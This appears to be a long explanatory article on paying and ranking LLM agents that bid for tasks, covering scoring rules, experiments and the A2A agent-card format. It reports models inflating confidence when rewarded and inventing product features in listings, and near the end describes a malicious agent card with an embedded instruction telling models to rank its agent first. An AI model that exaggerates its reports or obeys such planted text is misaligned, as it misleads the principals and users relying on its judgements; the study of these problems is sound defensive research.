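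In general, a winner with true chance p and cost c expects to gain its true surplus, pV − c, minus the best declared alternative, S. Its report affects only whether it gets the task, not the size of that gain. Winning therefore benefits the agent only when its true surplus is above S, and an honest report makes it win in exactly those cases, whatever the other agents report. If agent 1 reports a success chance of 1.0, it wins, receives 81 on success and pays 129 on failure, so it expects 0.5 × 81 − 0.5 × 129 − 30 = −54.

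Porter and colleagues prove that this mechanism has four properties:

- honesty is each agent's best strategy, whatever the others report;
- an honest agent never expects to lose by taking part;
- the principal never loses;
- the task goes to the agent with the highest surplus.

The principal is fully insured, because it ends up with 110 whether or not agent 3 succeeds. If agent 3 succeeds, the principal has work worth 210 and pays 100, and if agent 3 fails, the principal has no work and collects 110. The agent carries all the risk.

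An agent also has to work out that honesty is best, and language models don't always do so even in simpler auctions. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports 30 trials with each of two Llama models under the same mechanism. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid equalled its true value every time, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B's did only once. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) found that models in second-price auctions used strategies suited to auctions where the winner pays its own bid. One Gemini model that valued the item at $44 bid $43.90 to ensure a profit. Newer models more often derived the honest bid or simply stated that it was best.

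### Honest reports that are wrong

The mechanism makes agents report what they believe, but it can't make their beliefs accurate. Suppose agent 1 sincerely believes that it can't fail. It then makes the same report as the exaggerating agent and wins. It expects to gain 51 but loses 54 on average. The total surplus also falls by 54, from 129 to 75.

Newer designs have the same limit. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) proves that an honest seller never expects to lose by taking part, but it calculates that expectation from the seller's own belief.

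In this example, the overconfident agent bears more than the whole cost of its mistake, while the principal gains, receiving 129 instead of 110 because agent 3 is now the best alternative. Underconfidence reduces the principal's share. If agent 3 sincerely believed its chance was 0.7, it would declare a surplus of 87, and agent 2 would win with S = 87. The total surplus would fall by 19, and the principal's share would fall by 23, from 110 to 87.

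An average loss of 54 per task gives agent 1's operator a strong reason to improve its forecasts or stop bidding. This is useful because the operator knows the agent's scaffold better than the principal does. But the operator learns that the forecasts are poor only after repeated losses, and the principal may get poor allocations in the meantime.

Correcting the reports first and then paying by outcome can work, but an agent that disagrees with the correction has a reason to offset it by understating its cost. Suppose the principal lowers agent 1's stated chance of success from 1.0 to 0.7. Agent 1's declared surplus becomes 147 − 30 = 117, so it loses to agent 3. If it states a cost of zero, its declared surplus is 147 and it wins. Its payment doesn't depend on its stated cost, so it still believes that it will gain 51. A principal that corrects stated chances therefore also needs a way to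 check stated costs.

Even well-calibrated agents can have a reason to misreport if the other agents know something about the task that they don't. In the earlier example, two agents state 0.8 for tasks that look easy to them and 0.6 for tasks that look hard, and when both state 0.6, the winner succeeds only 54% of the time. With a task worth 100 and no costs, that winner expects a payoff of 54 − 60 = −6, so it would do better to state less than its honest estimate of 0.6. Porter and colleagues' proof avoids this problem by assuming that each agent knows its own chance of success.

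### Counting other agents' experience

*Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2009) drops that assumption. One example is a film company whose contractor honestly believes its images are good enough, although the company has repeatedly found them unusable. In the paper's mechanism, every agent reports its estimate of every agent's chance of success, including its own. The principal combines these estimates, for instance by a weighted average, and uses the result instead of the self-report.

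This can prevent some of the damage from sincere error. Suppose agent 1 reports a success chance of 1.0, the principal estimates 0.5 from its own records, and the two estimates are weighted equally. The combined estimate is 0.75, so agent 1's surplus is 157.5 − 30 = 127.5. That is just below agent 3's 129, if the combined estimate for agent 3 is still 0.9. If agent 1's self-report had a weight of 0.6 instead, agent 1 would win.

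Asking agents about each other gives them a new opportunity to lie. Ramchurn and colleagues show this with an example in which two agents have no costs, a task is worth 1, and the combined chance of success is the average of the two agents' opinions.

| | Opinion of agent 1 | Opinion of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Agent 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Agent 2 should win. But if agent 1 claims that agent 2 has no chance, agent 2's average drops to 0.3 and agent 1 wins. A simple extension of Porter and colleagues' rule would ignore agent 1's opinions when computing S and use only agent 2's opinion of itself, which is 0.6. Agent 1 would then expect to gain 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 by lying about agent 2, whereas it would have earned nothing by being honest.

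The remedy is to give the losing agents a stake in the outcome as well:

winner's payment = V × y − B
each loser's payment = V × y − winner's stated cost − B

Each agent has its own B, which depends only on the other agents' reports. After the winner has paid its cost, every agent's expected gain is the total surplus minus an amount it can't influence. Each agent's expected gain is therefore highest when the best agent wins.

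Giving every agent a stake can be expensive. In a variant where opinions range from 0.6 to 0.8, B can be 0.6. Both agents then receive 0.4 if the task succeeds and pay 0.6 if it fails, although only one of them does the work. The principal expects to pay at most 0.4 in total. If opinions can be as low as 0.3, setting B to 0.3 is a simple way to keep every agent willing to take part. The expected total can then reach 1.0, more than the task is worth on average. Ramchurn and colleagues suggest that the principal may prefer to keep B at 0.6 and let the least reliable agents drop out.

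The proof also assumes that the combined estimate is the true chance of success. In the example with equal weights, the combined estimate of 0.75 was still far above agent 1's true 0.5. The mechanism therefore needs an accurate combined estimate instead of accurate self-reports. Using opinions from several language models may not make the combined estimate accurate, because models from different developers often agreed on wrong forecasts in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. The principal's own records are probably a better second source.

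The calculation is easy for a single task but becomes hard when many principals request bundles of tasks and each bundle's value depends on who does the work. Ramchurn and colleagues prove that this general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. With 20 requesters and 15 agents, their program took up to 34 seconds for five tasks, 40 minutes for eight and three days for ten. Faster computers would reduce these times but not the exponential growth. The principal must also solve the problem several times to work out the payments.

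### Tasks that depend on each other

The four properties can't all hold when tasks are worth more together than separately. Suppose two tasks are worth 3 if both succeed and nothing otherwise, and each of two agents can do only one of them. If agent 1's cost were 2 and agent 2's were zero, the work would still be worthwhile, so an efficient mechanism would assign both tasks and pay agent 1 at least 2. If agent 1's cost were actually zero, it could still claim 2, so the principal must pay it at least 2 to keep it honest. The same argument applies to agent 2, so when both costs are zero, the principal pays at least 4 for work worth 3. Porter and colleagues' rule would pay each agent 3.

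In general, no mechanism can guarantee all four of these properties: the allocation is efficient, honest agents are willing to take part, honesty is each agent's best choice whatever the others report, and the principal never loses money. If the principal accepts possible losses, the other three can still hold. But when one task can't start until another succeeds, and the value also depends on combinations of tasks, no mechanism can guarantee even those three.

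Porter and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a delivery worth 20, where each leg costs 1 to attempt. Agent 1 owns a direct route with a 0.1 chance of success and the first leg of a two-leg route. Agent 2 owns the second leg. Each leg has a 0.5 chance of success, so the two-leg route is the better choice. Under a modified version of the mechanism, agent 2 receives 18 if the delivery arrives and pays 2 if it doesn't, for an expected gain of 2.5. But if agent 1's true chance on the first leg is zero, agent 2 never attempts its own leg and always loses 2. Agent 2 would have done better to report that it had no chance of success, because the delivery would then have gone by the direct route.

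The modified mechanism therefore makes honest reporting an agent's best strategy only if the other agents report their true chances of success. Agent 2 has the same incentives whether agent 1 lied or was sincerely overconfident. One agent's sincere error can thus give another a reason to misreport, which is a serious problem for workflows that pass unfinished work between language-model agents.

### Attitudes to risk

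All of these results assume that agents are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain. Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2016), in *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation*, prove that paying by outcome needs this assumption. In their model, agents can value an allocation in almost any way, including preferences about who works with whom. Honesty is best when the others are honest, for every possible set of agents, if and only if each agent's valuation v satisfies

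v(p) = p × v(success) + (1 − p) × v(failure)

for the chance of success p of any agent, with the other chances held fixed. Some particular groups of agents may still be honest when the condition fails, but there will be others in which someone gains by misreporting.

Aversion to losing money causes a similar problem in the three-agent example. After its cost, agent 3 gains 40 if it succeeds and loses 170 if it fails. If it weighs a loss 2.33 times as heavily as an equal gain, it values the contract at 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 170 × 2.33 = −3.6. It would rather lose the auction, and can do so by overstating its cost. The task then goes to agent 2, and total surplus falls by 19. This may well matter in practice, since all the models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment were risk-averse.

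The papers disagree about how a principal may combine opinions in a trust-based mechanism. Zhao and colleagues state, without giving the full proof, that the combined estimate of the chance of success must be linear in each opinion when the others are fixed. That allows averages and products but excludes S-shaped corrections such as Platt scaling. Ramchurn and colleagues say that any rule works. Their argument seems right for a single task, because if the combined estimate is the true chance of success, each agent's expected payment equals the total surplus minus a constant, whatever the shape of the rule.

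### Agents that cannot pay

An AI agent usually has no money of its own, so its operator would have to pay the charges for failure. If the principal can't collect them, exaggeration becomes profitable again. In the three-agent example, agent 1 could state a success probability of 1.0, receive 81 on success and pay nothing on failure. Its expected profit would be 0.5 × 81 − 30 = 10.5 instead of −54.

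The principal could ask for a deposit before work starts. A deposit of D lowers agent 1's expected gain from this lie to 10.5 − 0.5 × D, so a deposit above 21 would deter it. Other agents might need a larger deposit, and only a deposit that covers the full charge preserves the general guarantee. Porter and colleagues also consider adding a fixed sum to every agent's payment so that nobody loses, but reject this because it would cost the principal too much.

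Charges also give the principal a reason to lie. If agent 3 succeeds and the principal falsely reports a failure, the principal keeps work worth 210 and collects 110. Ramchurn and colleagues argue that a principal would avoid this because it wants good agents to stay solvent and available. That safeguard is weak when the task is a one-off or many other agents are available. A test or judge that neither side controls would be a better safeguard.

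In *Matching Tasks to Agents*, Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026) avoid charges entirely. Their principal pays only for success, and the chosen agent can decline the work after seeing the payment offered. An agent with chance p of success and cost c expects pb − c from a success payment of b, so it will work only if b is at least c/p. This is the break-even bid that Fradkin and Krishnan used in MarketBench, with the penalty for failure left out.

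Only the ratio c/p affects the agent's incentives. The agent's expected gain is p × (b − c/p), so two agents with the same ratio rank all possible payments in the same order, even if one is much more reliable. In the three-agent example, the ratios are 60, 100 and 67. Agent 1 has the lowest ratio but also the smallest surplus, so a principal that paid only for success and chose the agent with the lowest ratio would pick the wrong one.

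To choose better, the principal in this mechanism must already know how likely each combination of cost and reliability is for each agent, which it could estimate from past results. Porter and colleagues' mechanism works without this knowledge, so avoiding charges makes the principal more dependent on its records.

Bollini and colleagues show how to compute the most profitable mechanism of this kind for one task. With N agents and K possible types of each, it earns at least 1/(NK) of what a principal that knew every agent's type could earn, or one sixth for three agents with two types each. The principal can reach this minimum by choosing one agent and one price in advance, and in the worst case no mechanism does much better. With several tasks, there may be no most profitable mechanism, because the principal can keep increasing its profit by making some assignments rarer and their success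 payments larger.

### Who pays for a cost overrun

Porter and colleagues' main mechanism is a fixed-price contract in which the price depends on the attempt's outcome but not on its actual cost. If agent 3's attempt costs 90 instead of the stated 60, the agent's expected gain falls from 19 to −11, and the principal still gets 110.

If the principal can verify costs afterwards, it can use a cost-based contract instead. Porter and colleagues propose reimbursing the actual cost and adding a bonus proportional to the surplus actually achieved. In one version, the payment is

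actual cost + k × (V × y − actual cost − S)

where k is a positive share chosen by the principal. With k = 1, the actual cost cancels and the payment is V × y − S, the same as in the fixed-price contract. Smaller values of k move cost overruns and the risk of failure to the principal. These are the expected results for agent 3.

| | Agent's gain, k = 1 | Principal's gain, k = 1 | Agent's gain, k = 0.1 | Principal's gain, k = 0.1 |
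|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt costs 60, as stated | 19 | 110 | 1.9 | 127.1 |
| Attempt costs 90 | −11 | 110 | −1.1 | 100.1 |

At k = 0.1, the principal bears 27 of the overrun of 30. The agent's loss on a failed attempt that costs 60 falls from 170 to 17. The agent receives 43 towards the 60 it spent, so it doesn't have to pay a charge. This makes the contract much more suitable for agents with little money.

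The incentive to be honest shrinks by the same factor. Agent 1 would lose 5.4 instead of 54 by stating 1.0. The agent also has less reason to save tokens, since each extra unit of cost reduces its bonus by only a tenth of a unit.

Cost-based payment depends on reliable bills. An operator that spent 60 but billed 90 would gain 30 from the overcharge and lose only 3 of its bonus. A log of tokens used helps verify a bill if a separate company runs the model and sets the price. The log is weaker evidence if the operator runs its own model, because the principal then has to find out what those tokens cost the operator.

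Agents tend to underestimate their token use, so overruns are likely under both fixed-price and cost-based contracts. Under a fixed price, the operator bears the loss and can improve the agent's forecasts or change its scaffold. With a cost-based contract, the principal needs a spending limit and should use each agent's record to correct its stated costs before comparing agents.

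## Experiments on deliberate exaggeration

Theory identifies payments that make honest estimates worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether language models exaggerate when exaggeration is rewarded, or stop when it is no longer rewarded. To test this, an experimenter has to change the reward for a high estimate while keeping the agent's actual belief the same.

### Asking again when a high estimate wins

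Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested for deliberate exaggeration with 200 web searches. For each search, six agents found documents and stated how confident they were that the documents were relevant. The researchers then kept the documents, the evidence and the initial confidence fixed, and asked each agent for its confidence again under three sets of rules. Under the neutral rules, nothing depended on the answer. Under the second set, the system would use the documents from the two agents that reported the highest confidence. The third set added a reward based on the Brier score.

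| Rules | Average change from neutral | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents crossing the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.185 | 0% |
| Places for the two highest reports | +0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Places plus Brier reward | +0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

The cutoff is the confidence an agent needed to be among the top two, and the last column covers only agents that started below it. Both increases are too large to be due to chance.

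The models' answers changed by 0.185 on average even under the neutral rules, so the table shows increases over the neutral reports rather than the initial ones.

When almost every agent below the cutoff claims to be above it, the ranking becomes nearly useless. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect on 50 database faults, with six specialist agents competing to have their diagnoses among the two passed on. A program chose the most profitable report for each agent, so the test shows what full exaggeration would do, not how models behave. The two chosen diagnoses met the benchmark's standard for success in 90.7% of cases when reports were honest, 62.7% when agents were rewarded for being chosen and also received a Brier reward, and 50.0% when they were rewarded only for being chosen.

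### Why the Brier reward fails near the cutoff

A report that differs from the agent's belief by d worsens its expected Brier score by d², as the previous section showed. If the reward has weight η, exaggerating by d therefore costs the agent ηd². Crossing the cutoff brings a fixed benefit b, however small the exaggeration. Exaggerating is profitable whenever

b > ηd²

With a penalty weight of η = 1, an agent that is 0.05 short of the cutoff incurs a penalty of 0.0025 for crossing it. If the place is worth 1, the principal would need a weight above 400 to deter this agent, and above 10,000 to deter one that is 0.01 short. No finite weight deters every agent, because some agent may always be closer to the cutoff.

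Zhou, Zhang and colleagues set both b and η to 1. Even exaggerating from 0 to 1 would then lose an agent no more than the place was worth, so practically every agent below the cutoff would gain by crossing it, as long as the others were honest. The 48.4% that stayed below gave up that gain. The Brier reward reduced exaggeration anyway, perhaps because the models took the mention of accuracy as a reason to be careful. A principal can't rely on this effect, because when the researchers later gave the models a tool that calculated their payoffs, 75.3% crossed the cutoff under the same kind of reward.

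### Deducting the value of winning

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows how to get honest forecasts from experts who care about the decision that follows. In one example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall depending on the forecast, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor should pay the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the chosen venue is worth to the forecaster. The forecaster then gains nothing by influencing the choice and has only the score to maximise. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honest forecasting the best strategy in this setting has this form.

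Zhou, Zhang and colleagues call their version compensated proper scoring. With the score defined as 1 − (r − y)², where r is the report and y the outcome, the payments are

winner: η × score − b
loser: η × score

The winner also enjoys the benefit b from its place, so every agent ends up with η × score, whether it wins or loses.

An agent may still refuse to take part. Suppose b and η are both 1 and an agent believes its chance of success is 0.6. Its expected score is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76, so if it wins, it pays the principal 0.24 on average. If it thought it would get the place anyway, it would do better to make no report and keep the full benefit of 1. Adding 0.25 to every payment removes this problem for any belief, because the expected loss of score under an honest report is never more than 0.25.

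The principal can promise to deduct the value of whatever it decides without revealing in advance how it will choose. But it has to know that value, which for an agent's operator may include future business as well as the profit on the task. If the principal deducts 0.01 too little and η is 1, an agent can profit by exaggerating by less than 0.1. Boutilier points out that such errors do limited harm, since a principal is nearly indifferent between options close to the cutoff. In this example, the exaggerating winner would be at most ten percentage points less likely to succeed than the honest agent it displaced.

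### Charging for displacement

Audited pivot scoring, the mechanism that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues propose, keeps the deduction and the score and adds two more terms. The winner receives credit if its contribution proves good, and it pays for the value that the other agents could have provided in its place. With a single place worth 1 to the principal, the winner's payment is

y − s − b + η × score

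where s is the highest probability that any other agent stated. Losers receive η × score. The part y − s is the outcome payment of Porter and colleagues for a task worth 1 with no costs.

Suppose an agent believes its chance of success is 0.60 and its strongest rival reports 0.65. The agent can win by reporting 0.66. The table shows its average gain compared with reporting honestly, again with b and η equal to 1.

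| Payment | Expected gain from stating 0.66 |
|---|---|
| Place only | +1 |
| Place plus Brier reward | +0.9964 |
| Compensated scoring | −0.0036 |
| Audited pivot scoring | −0.0536 |

Both remedies make exaggeration unprofitable, but under compensated scoring the loss is so small that an agent could easily miss it. The loss is about 15 times as large under audited pivot scoring, because the agent also pays 0.65 for a place in which it expects to produce only 0.60.

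Without the Brier term, the displacement charge would let an agent that should lose report any number below its rival's without penalty. In one of the replayed cases, an agent whose actual estimate was 0.165 would have done equally well with any report between 0.01 and 0.36. Such misreports wouldn't change the winner, but they would spoil the record that a principal needs for recalibration.

### How models responded to the two remedies

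To test the remedies, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues gave the models a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report without marking the best one. The models then chose their own reports.

| | Brier reward, no deduction | Compensated scoring | Audited pivot scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from initial confidence | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Agents crossing the cutoff | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
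| Searches with the same ranked winners as under honesty | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Reports with the highest available payoff | 78.3% | 93.7% | 86.7% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.729 | 0.412 | 0.403 |

Both remedies nearly eliminated exaggeration. The simpler one kept reports closer to the initial confidence and reproduced the honest ranking more often, by 7 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 12.5). Fewer agents crossed the cutoff under audited pivot scoring. Only about six did, while the ranking changed in 29 searches, so most of the changes must have come from other errors, such as agents underreporting or the two winners swapping places.

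Reports under audited pivot scoring had a Brier score of 0.403, while the agents' initial beliefs had a score of about 0.414. Some reports therefore moved away from the agents' beliefs and happened to become more accurate, so audited pivot scoring's lower Brier score isn't evidence that it made agents more honest.

The agents' beliefs were poor to begin with. A forecast of 0.5 for everything would have had a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. The large model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.138, but the small models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored 0.528 and 0.575. When agents report honestly, they pass these errors on to the principal unchanged. A method in which agents discuss and revise their confidence lowered the Brier score of the beliefs from 0.414 to 0.198, but the ranking quality of the documents chosen from honest reports fell from 0.453 to 0.364, where 1 is perfect. The revised beliefs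 were more accurate on average but less useful for choosing between agents.

The evidence for audited pivot scoring, the more complex mechanism, comes from simulated mistakes. When a program always picked the report with the highest payoff, its reports were perfectly honest under both remedies. With random errors added to the calculated payoffs, typically of 0.05, agents made reports that changed the allocation 18.6% of the time under compensated scoring and 11.2% under audited pivot scoring. Compensated scoring matched the lower rate only when its weight η was about eight times as high, which also makes the score payments eight times as large. This advantage did not appear in the ranking of winners for the models with the calculator, so their mistakes were probably not like random noise.

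Audited pivot scoring is also more robust when the principal misjudges the value of winning. With an error of 5%, it reproduced the honest ranking in 46.5% of searches, compared with about 15% for compensated scoring. The single-place example shows why. If the principal deducts 0.95 for a place worth 1, an agent can profit under compensated scoring when it is up to 0.22 short of the cutoff, since 0.22² is about 0.05, but under audited pivot scoring only when it is less than 0.05 short. A principal will rarely know the value of winning to within 5%, so neither result is reassuring.

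### The cost of rare audits

Both remedies require the principal to know the true outcomes, including those of agents that didn't win. The principal can save money by auditing a random sample and dividing each audited reward by the probability of the audit. This keeps the average payment the same but makes individual payments vary much more.

Suppose an agent honestly states 0.8, wins against a rival that states 0.65, and faces an audit one time in ten. The value of the place and its deduction cancel. The agent loses 0.65 whenever there is no audit. If there is an audit, it gains 18.95 for a success or 2.95 for a failure. Its average gain is 0.99, the same as with certain audits, but it may lose 0.65 on many tasks before it gains anything.

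At this audit rate, the variance of payments was 15.4 times its full-audit level in the web searches and 30.1 times in the database test. In more than half of the cases, the principal audited none of the six agents. This variance could deter risk-averse agents, and an operator with little money might run out before the first large reward. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used a default audit rate of 30%, and their results suggest that a principal should be wary of going much lower.

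### From search results to future tasks

The agents in these experiments reported their confidence after finding their documents, so the principal could check the losers' work as well as the winners'. When agents bid for a future task, the losers produce nothing to check unless the principal pays for extra attempts. Scoring only the winner wouldn't solve this, because the expected score would give agents another reason to win.

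Four of the six agents ran on small models, and the two remedies worked only in tests with a payoff calculator. An operator could supply one, but it would have to calculate from the agent's true belief. The payoffs were only numbers in a prompt. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) found that fictional stakes can affect how models answer. In its pilot, models bet imaginary coins on their judgements. About 99% of the judgements backed by at least 40,000 coins were right, while those with tiny bets were much less reliable.

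Models don't always follow their incentives, however. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), GPT-5.1 agents sold services to customers who knew less than they did. The sellers often set prices at which customers would lose on average, so many markets collapsed. With repeated rounds, the sellers quickly lowered their prices and customers returned. How a model responds to a payment in a single test may therefore poorly predict how it behaves after some experience.

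### Truthful bids and mistaken bids

In the August 2026 study *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 in all 30 trials. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The study used bid messages designed for A2A, the protocol through which agents contact each other, and MCP (Model Context Protocol), which connects agents to tools.

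The right bidder still won every time with both models, because even a bid of 75 was above the next-highest value of 65. A principal that looked only at who won would have seen no difference between the models. Against a rival with a value of 80, some of the smaller model's bids would have lost. The measurement also depended on how bids were extracted from the responses. In a first run, the program took the first number in Llama 4 Scout's response as its bid, which made the model look less truthful than it was.

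*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares five models with people in several kinds of auction. The latest version, from September 2026, reconstructs the human figures from published summaries. The table shows the average error in second-price auctions, as a percentage of the average correct bid.

| Bidder | Average error | Usual direction |
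|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | Above true value |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | Below |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | Above |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | Below |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | Almost exact |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | Below |

GPT-5-mini was the only one of the five models that reasoned at length before answering. The bidders in these auctions were buyers. For an agent selling its work, the equivalent of a low bid would be asking for more than its cost. In a second-price auction, none of these errors could have been a successful strategy.

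A principal can reduce such errors by changing how it runs or describes the auction. When the price rose step by step and bidders only had to decide whether to stay in, GPT-4o's average error fell from 10.7% to 0.8%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also improved when bids stayed sealed but each was described as the price at which the bidder would drop out of a rising-price auction. Gemini 2.0 Flash did not improve, but its bids were already close to truthful.

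Agents' truthfulness also depends on whether they can gain by lying. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents were almost perfectly honest when they picked in random order, a rule under which nobody gains by misstating their preferences. They were less honest under a rule that can reward manipulation, even though people often feel safe telling the truth under it.

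Inflated bids aren't always attempts to win. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tested six small reasoning models on auctions in which the winner pays its own bid. The models sometimes did not choose the best bid even when their own written calculations ranked it first. Their wrong answers leaned towards the highest bid available, which would look the same as exaggeration to a principal.

### Telling exaggeration from error

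A poor record alone doesn't show whether an agent exaggerated or sincerely overestimated itself. Arghal and colleagues show that this ambiguity encourages exaggeration in a two-round model where agents earn a fee whenever a user hires them. The more the user trusts an agent, the more failures the user will forgive. If the user believed that every agent was honest, the user would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. An agent could then exaggerate without damaging its reputation for honesty, so universal honesty can't last in the model.

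Penalties based on the record alone also risk punishing honest agents. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models competed for sales by writing product listings for a simulated marketplace. Despite an instruction to be honest, they made up product features in 63% to 80% of listings, depending on the model. The only evidence available to the marketplace was customer complaints, some of which were mistaken. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise a seller only when its complaint rate exceeds that of honest sellers. A principal could similarly allow for the failures expected of a calibrated agent, but this would not distinguish an exaggerating agent from a sincerely overconfident one.

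Yang and colleagues could separate these motives because they controlled the payoff. The models made up features freely when there was no penalty, and much less often when doing so lowered their ratings and sales. But they cut back only if they also received a short note, sent after a rating fell, reminding them to reconsider their behaviour. Explaining the rating system in the prompt did not produce the same kind of self-correction.

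Asking for an agent's confidence a second time, when nothing depends on the answer, can similarly separate exaggeration from sincere error. Suppose an agent states an average confidence of 0.80 in its bids but 0.65 for the same tasks when asked neutrally, and it completes 60% of them. Of the 20-point gap between its bids and its success rate, 15 points are exaggeration and 5 are sincere error. A change in payment could remove only the exaggeration.

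Arghal and colleagues tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice mathematics questions, with and without an incentive to exaggerate. When asked directly, the model had an average confidence of 82.2% and an accuracy of 72.6%, a gap of 9.6 points. When a confident report could earn it a fee, the gap doubled to 19.2 points. About half of the larger gap was therefore error rather than deliberate exaggeration.

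The incentive also made the reports less informative. When the model was asked directly, its average confidence was 28.5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. With the fee at stake, the difference fell to 13.9 points because the model raised its confidence more for wrong answers. Recalibration can't restore the lost distinction between right and wrong answers.

A test for deliberate exaggeration must compare answers to two questions that differ only in what the agent stands to gain, because other changes in wording can also raise confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that attitude cues in the prompt consistently did so in three small models. The experiment by Arghal and colleagues changed more than the incentive. Its version with a fee also told the model that it was a "strategic" agent, and some of the increase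 may be due to that label. The neutral question in the web-search experiment is a better control, since it asked for a second report in the same setting with different payoffs.

One neutral answer isn't enough to show that an agent exaggerated. If the neutral answers in the web searches varied at random around the initial ones, a single difference of 0.2 could easily arise by chance, but the average difference over 100 independent tasks would be accurate to within about 0.05. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie under pressure, asks about the same claim three times without pressure. If the answers are inconsistent, it records that the model has no belief about the claim and doesn't count its statement under pressure as a lie.

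Outside an experiment, the agent must also believe that its answer to the neutral question will have no consequences. If its operator knows that the principal will use the difference between the two answers to mark down future bids, the agent can hide the gap by exaggerating both times. A principal could make the question closer to neutral by assigning some tasks at random, announcing this before the agents report, and paying them only for accuracy. Reports could then no longer win those tasks, but an operator that wanted to protect its exaggerated bids elsewhere might still give up a little accuracy payment to keep its reports consistent.

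## Agents from different developers

A principal that runs its own agents knows which model each one uses, sets its scaffold and budget, and keeps its logs. When another developer hosts the agent online, the principal sees only the agent's bids, results and description of itself. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a common language that lets independent and "potentially opaque" systems work together without access to each other's internals.

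### What the principal cannot see

The same stated probability can correspond to different success rates for different agents, as MarketBench showed with six models. A principal can correct for this once it has enough of an agent's results, but it has none for an unfamiliar agent. Results from other agents built on the same model would help only if the principal knew which model the agent used, and even then, results from one scaffold may not apply to another.

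An agent's operator profits from winning work and controls everything between the model's estimate and the bid, so it can, for example, add 0.1 to every predicted probability of success. Experiments in which some models bid truthfully therefore don't show that agents built on those models will do the same.

An operator can also replace the model behind an address with a cheaper one, and the principal may notice no change except in the results. If the agent starts losing work because of those results, the operator can register it again under a new name. Each buyer knows only about its own dealings with the agent, so it won't know if an earlier buyer had a bad experience.

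### What an agent card contains

Under A2A, an operator advertises an agent by publishing an agent card, a structured text file at a standard location on its website. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1 of the protocol, lists 14 fields for the card, eight of them required. The table compares these fields with what a principal would want to know.

| Question | What the card provides |
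|---|---|
| What can the agent do? | A list of skills, described in free text with tags and optional example requests |
| How often does it succeed? | No field |
| What does an attempt cost, and how long does it take? | No field |
| What evidence supports the claims? | No field, only an optional link to documentation |
| Which model and scaffold does it use? | No field, only a version number that the operator chooses |
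| Who runs it? | An optional company name and website |
| Has anyone altered the card? | Optional signatures |

The "capabilities" field covers technical features, such as whether the agent can stream its answers. The reference describes skills as behaviours the agent "is likely to succeed at", but there is no place to state that likelihood as a number.

Operators can add information through extensions, which have a unique address, a description and free-form parameters. An extension could hold a success rate, a price and a link to test results. But the figures for two agents would be comparable only if their developers used the same extension and measured success the same way.

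A card is the wrong place for an estimate about a particular task because the operator writes the card before seeing the task. Agents can instead send such estimates in A2A messages, which can contain any structured data, but the protocol doesn't define what a bid should contain.

### What a signature proves

To sign a card, an operator first converts it to a standard form, with entries in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. The operator then signs the result with a private key. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the client checks the signature with the matching public key, which it fetches from an address given with the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the card since the operator signed it.

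The client still has to decide whether to trust the key, since an impostor can sign a false card with its own key. Many clients may not verify signatures at all. Signing and verification are both optional in AG2, a framework for building agents, according to its *Card Signing*.

A valid signature from a known key shows that the key's holder published the card and that nobody has altered it, but not that the agent can do what the card claims. The signature stays valid after the operator replaces the model, because the card hasn't changed.

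### Deceptive cards

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) searched 36.1 million web domains for agent cards and found 310 valid ones. Two people labelled each card from its text and agreed on 300 of them before discussing the rest. They classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised Einstein, an agent for analysing cryptocurrencies, with a claimed accuracy of 94.7%. It also included an instruction that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" whenever a model recommended such tools.

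The search covered only cards at the standard public location, so it missed any in private registries. A benign label means the text showed no sign of deception. Nobody gave the agents any tasks, so the study doesn't show how many of the 310 could do what they advertised.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also had nine language models judge the cards. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and 14 of the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also 46% of the benign cards, which would make it a poor filter.

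A second test used 60 benign cards, each altered in ten ways. GPT-5.5 caught 97% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. One alteration added exaggerated or unsupported performance claims. GPT-5.5 caught all 60 of these cards, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 75%, and the small open-weight model Phi-4 17%.

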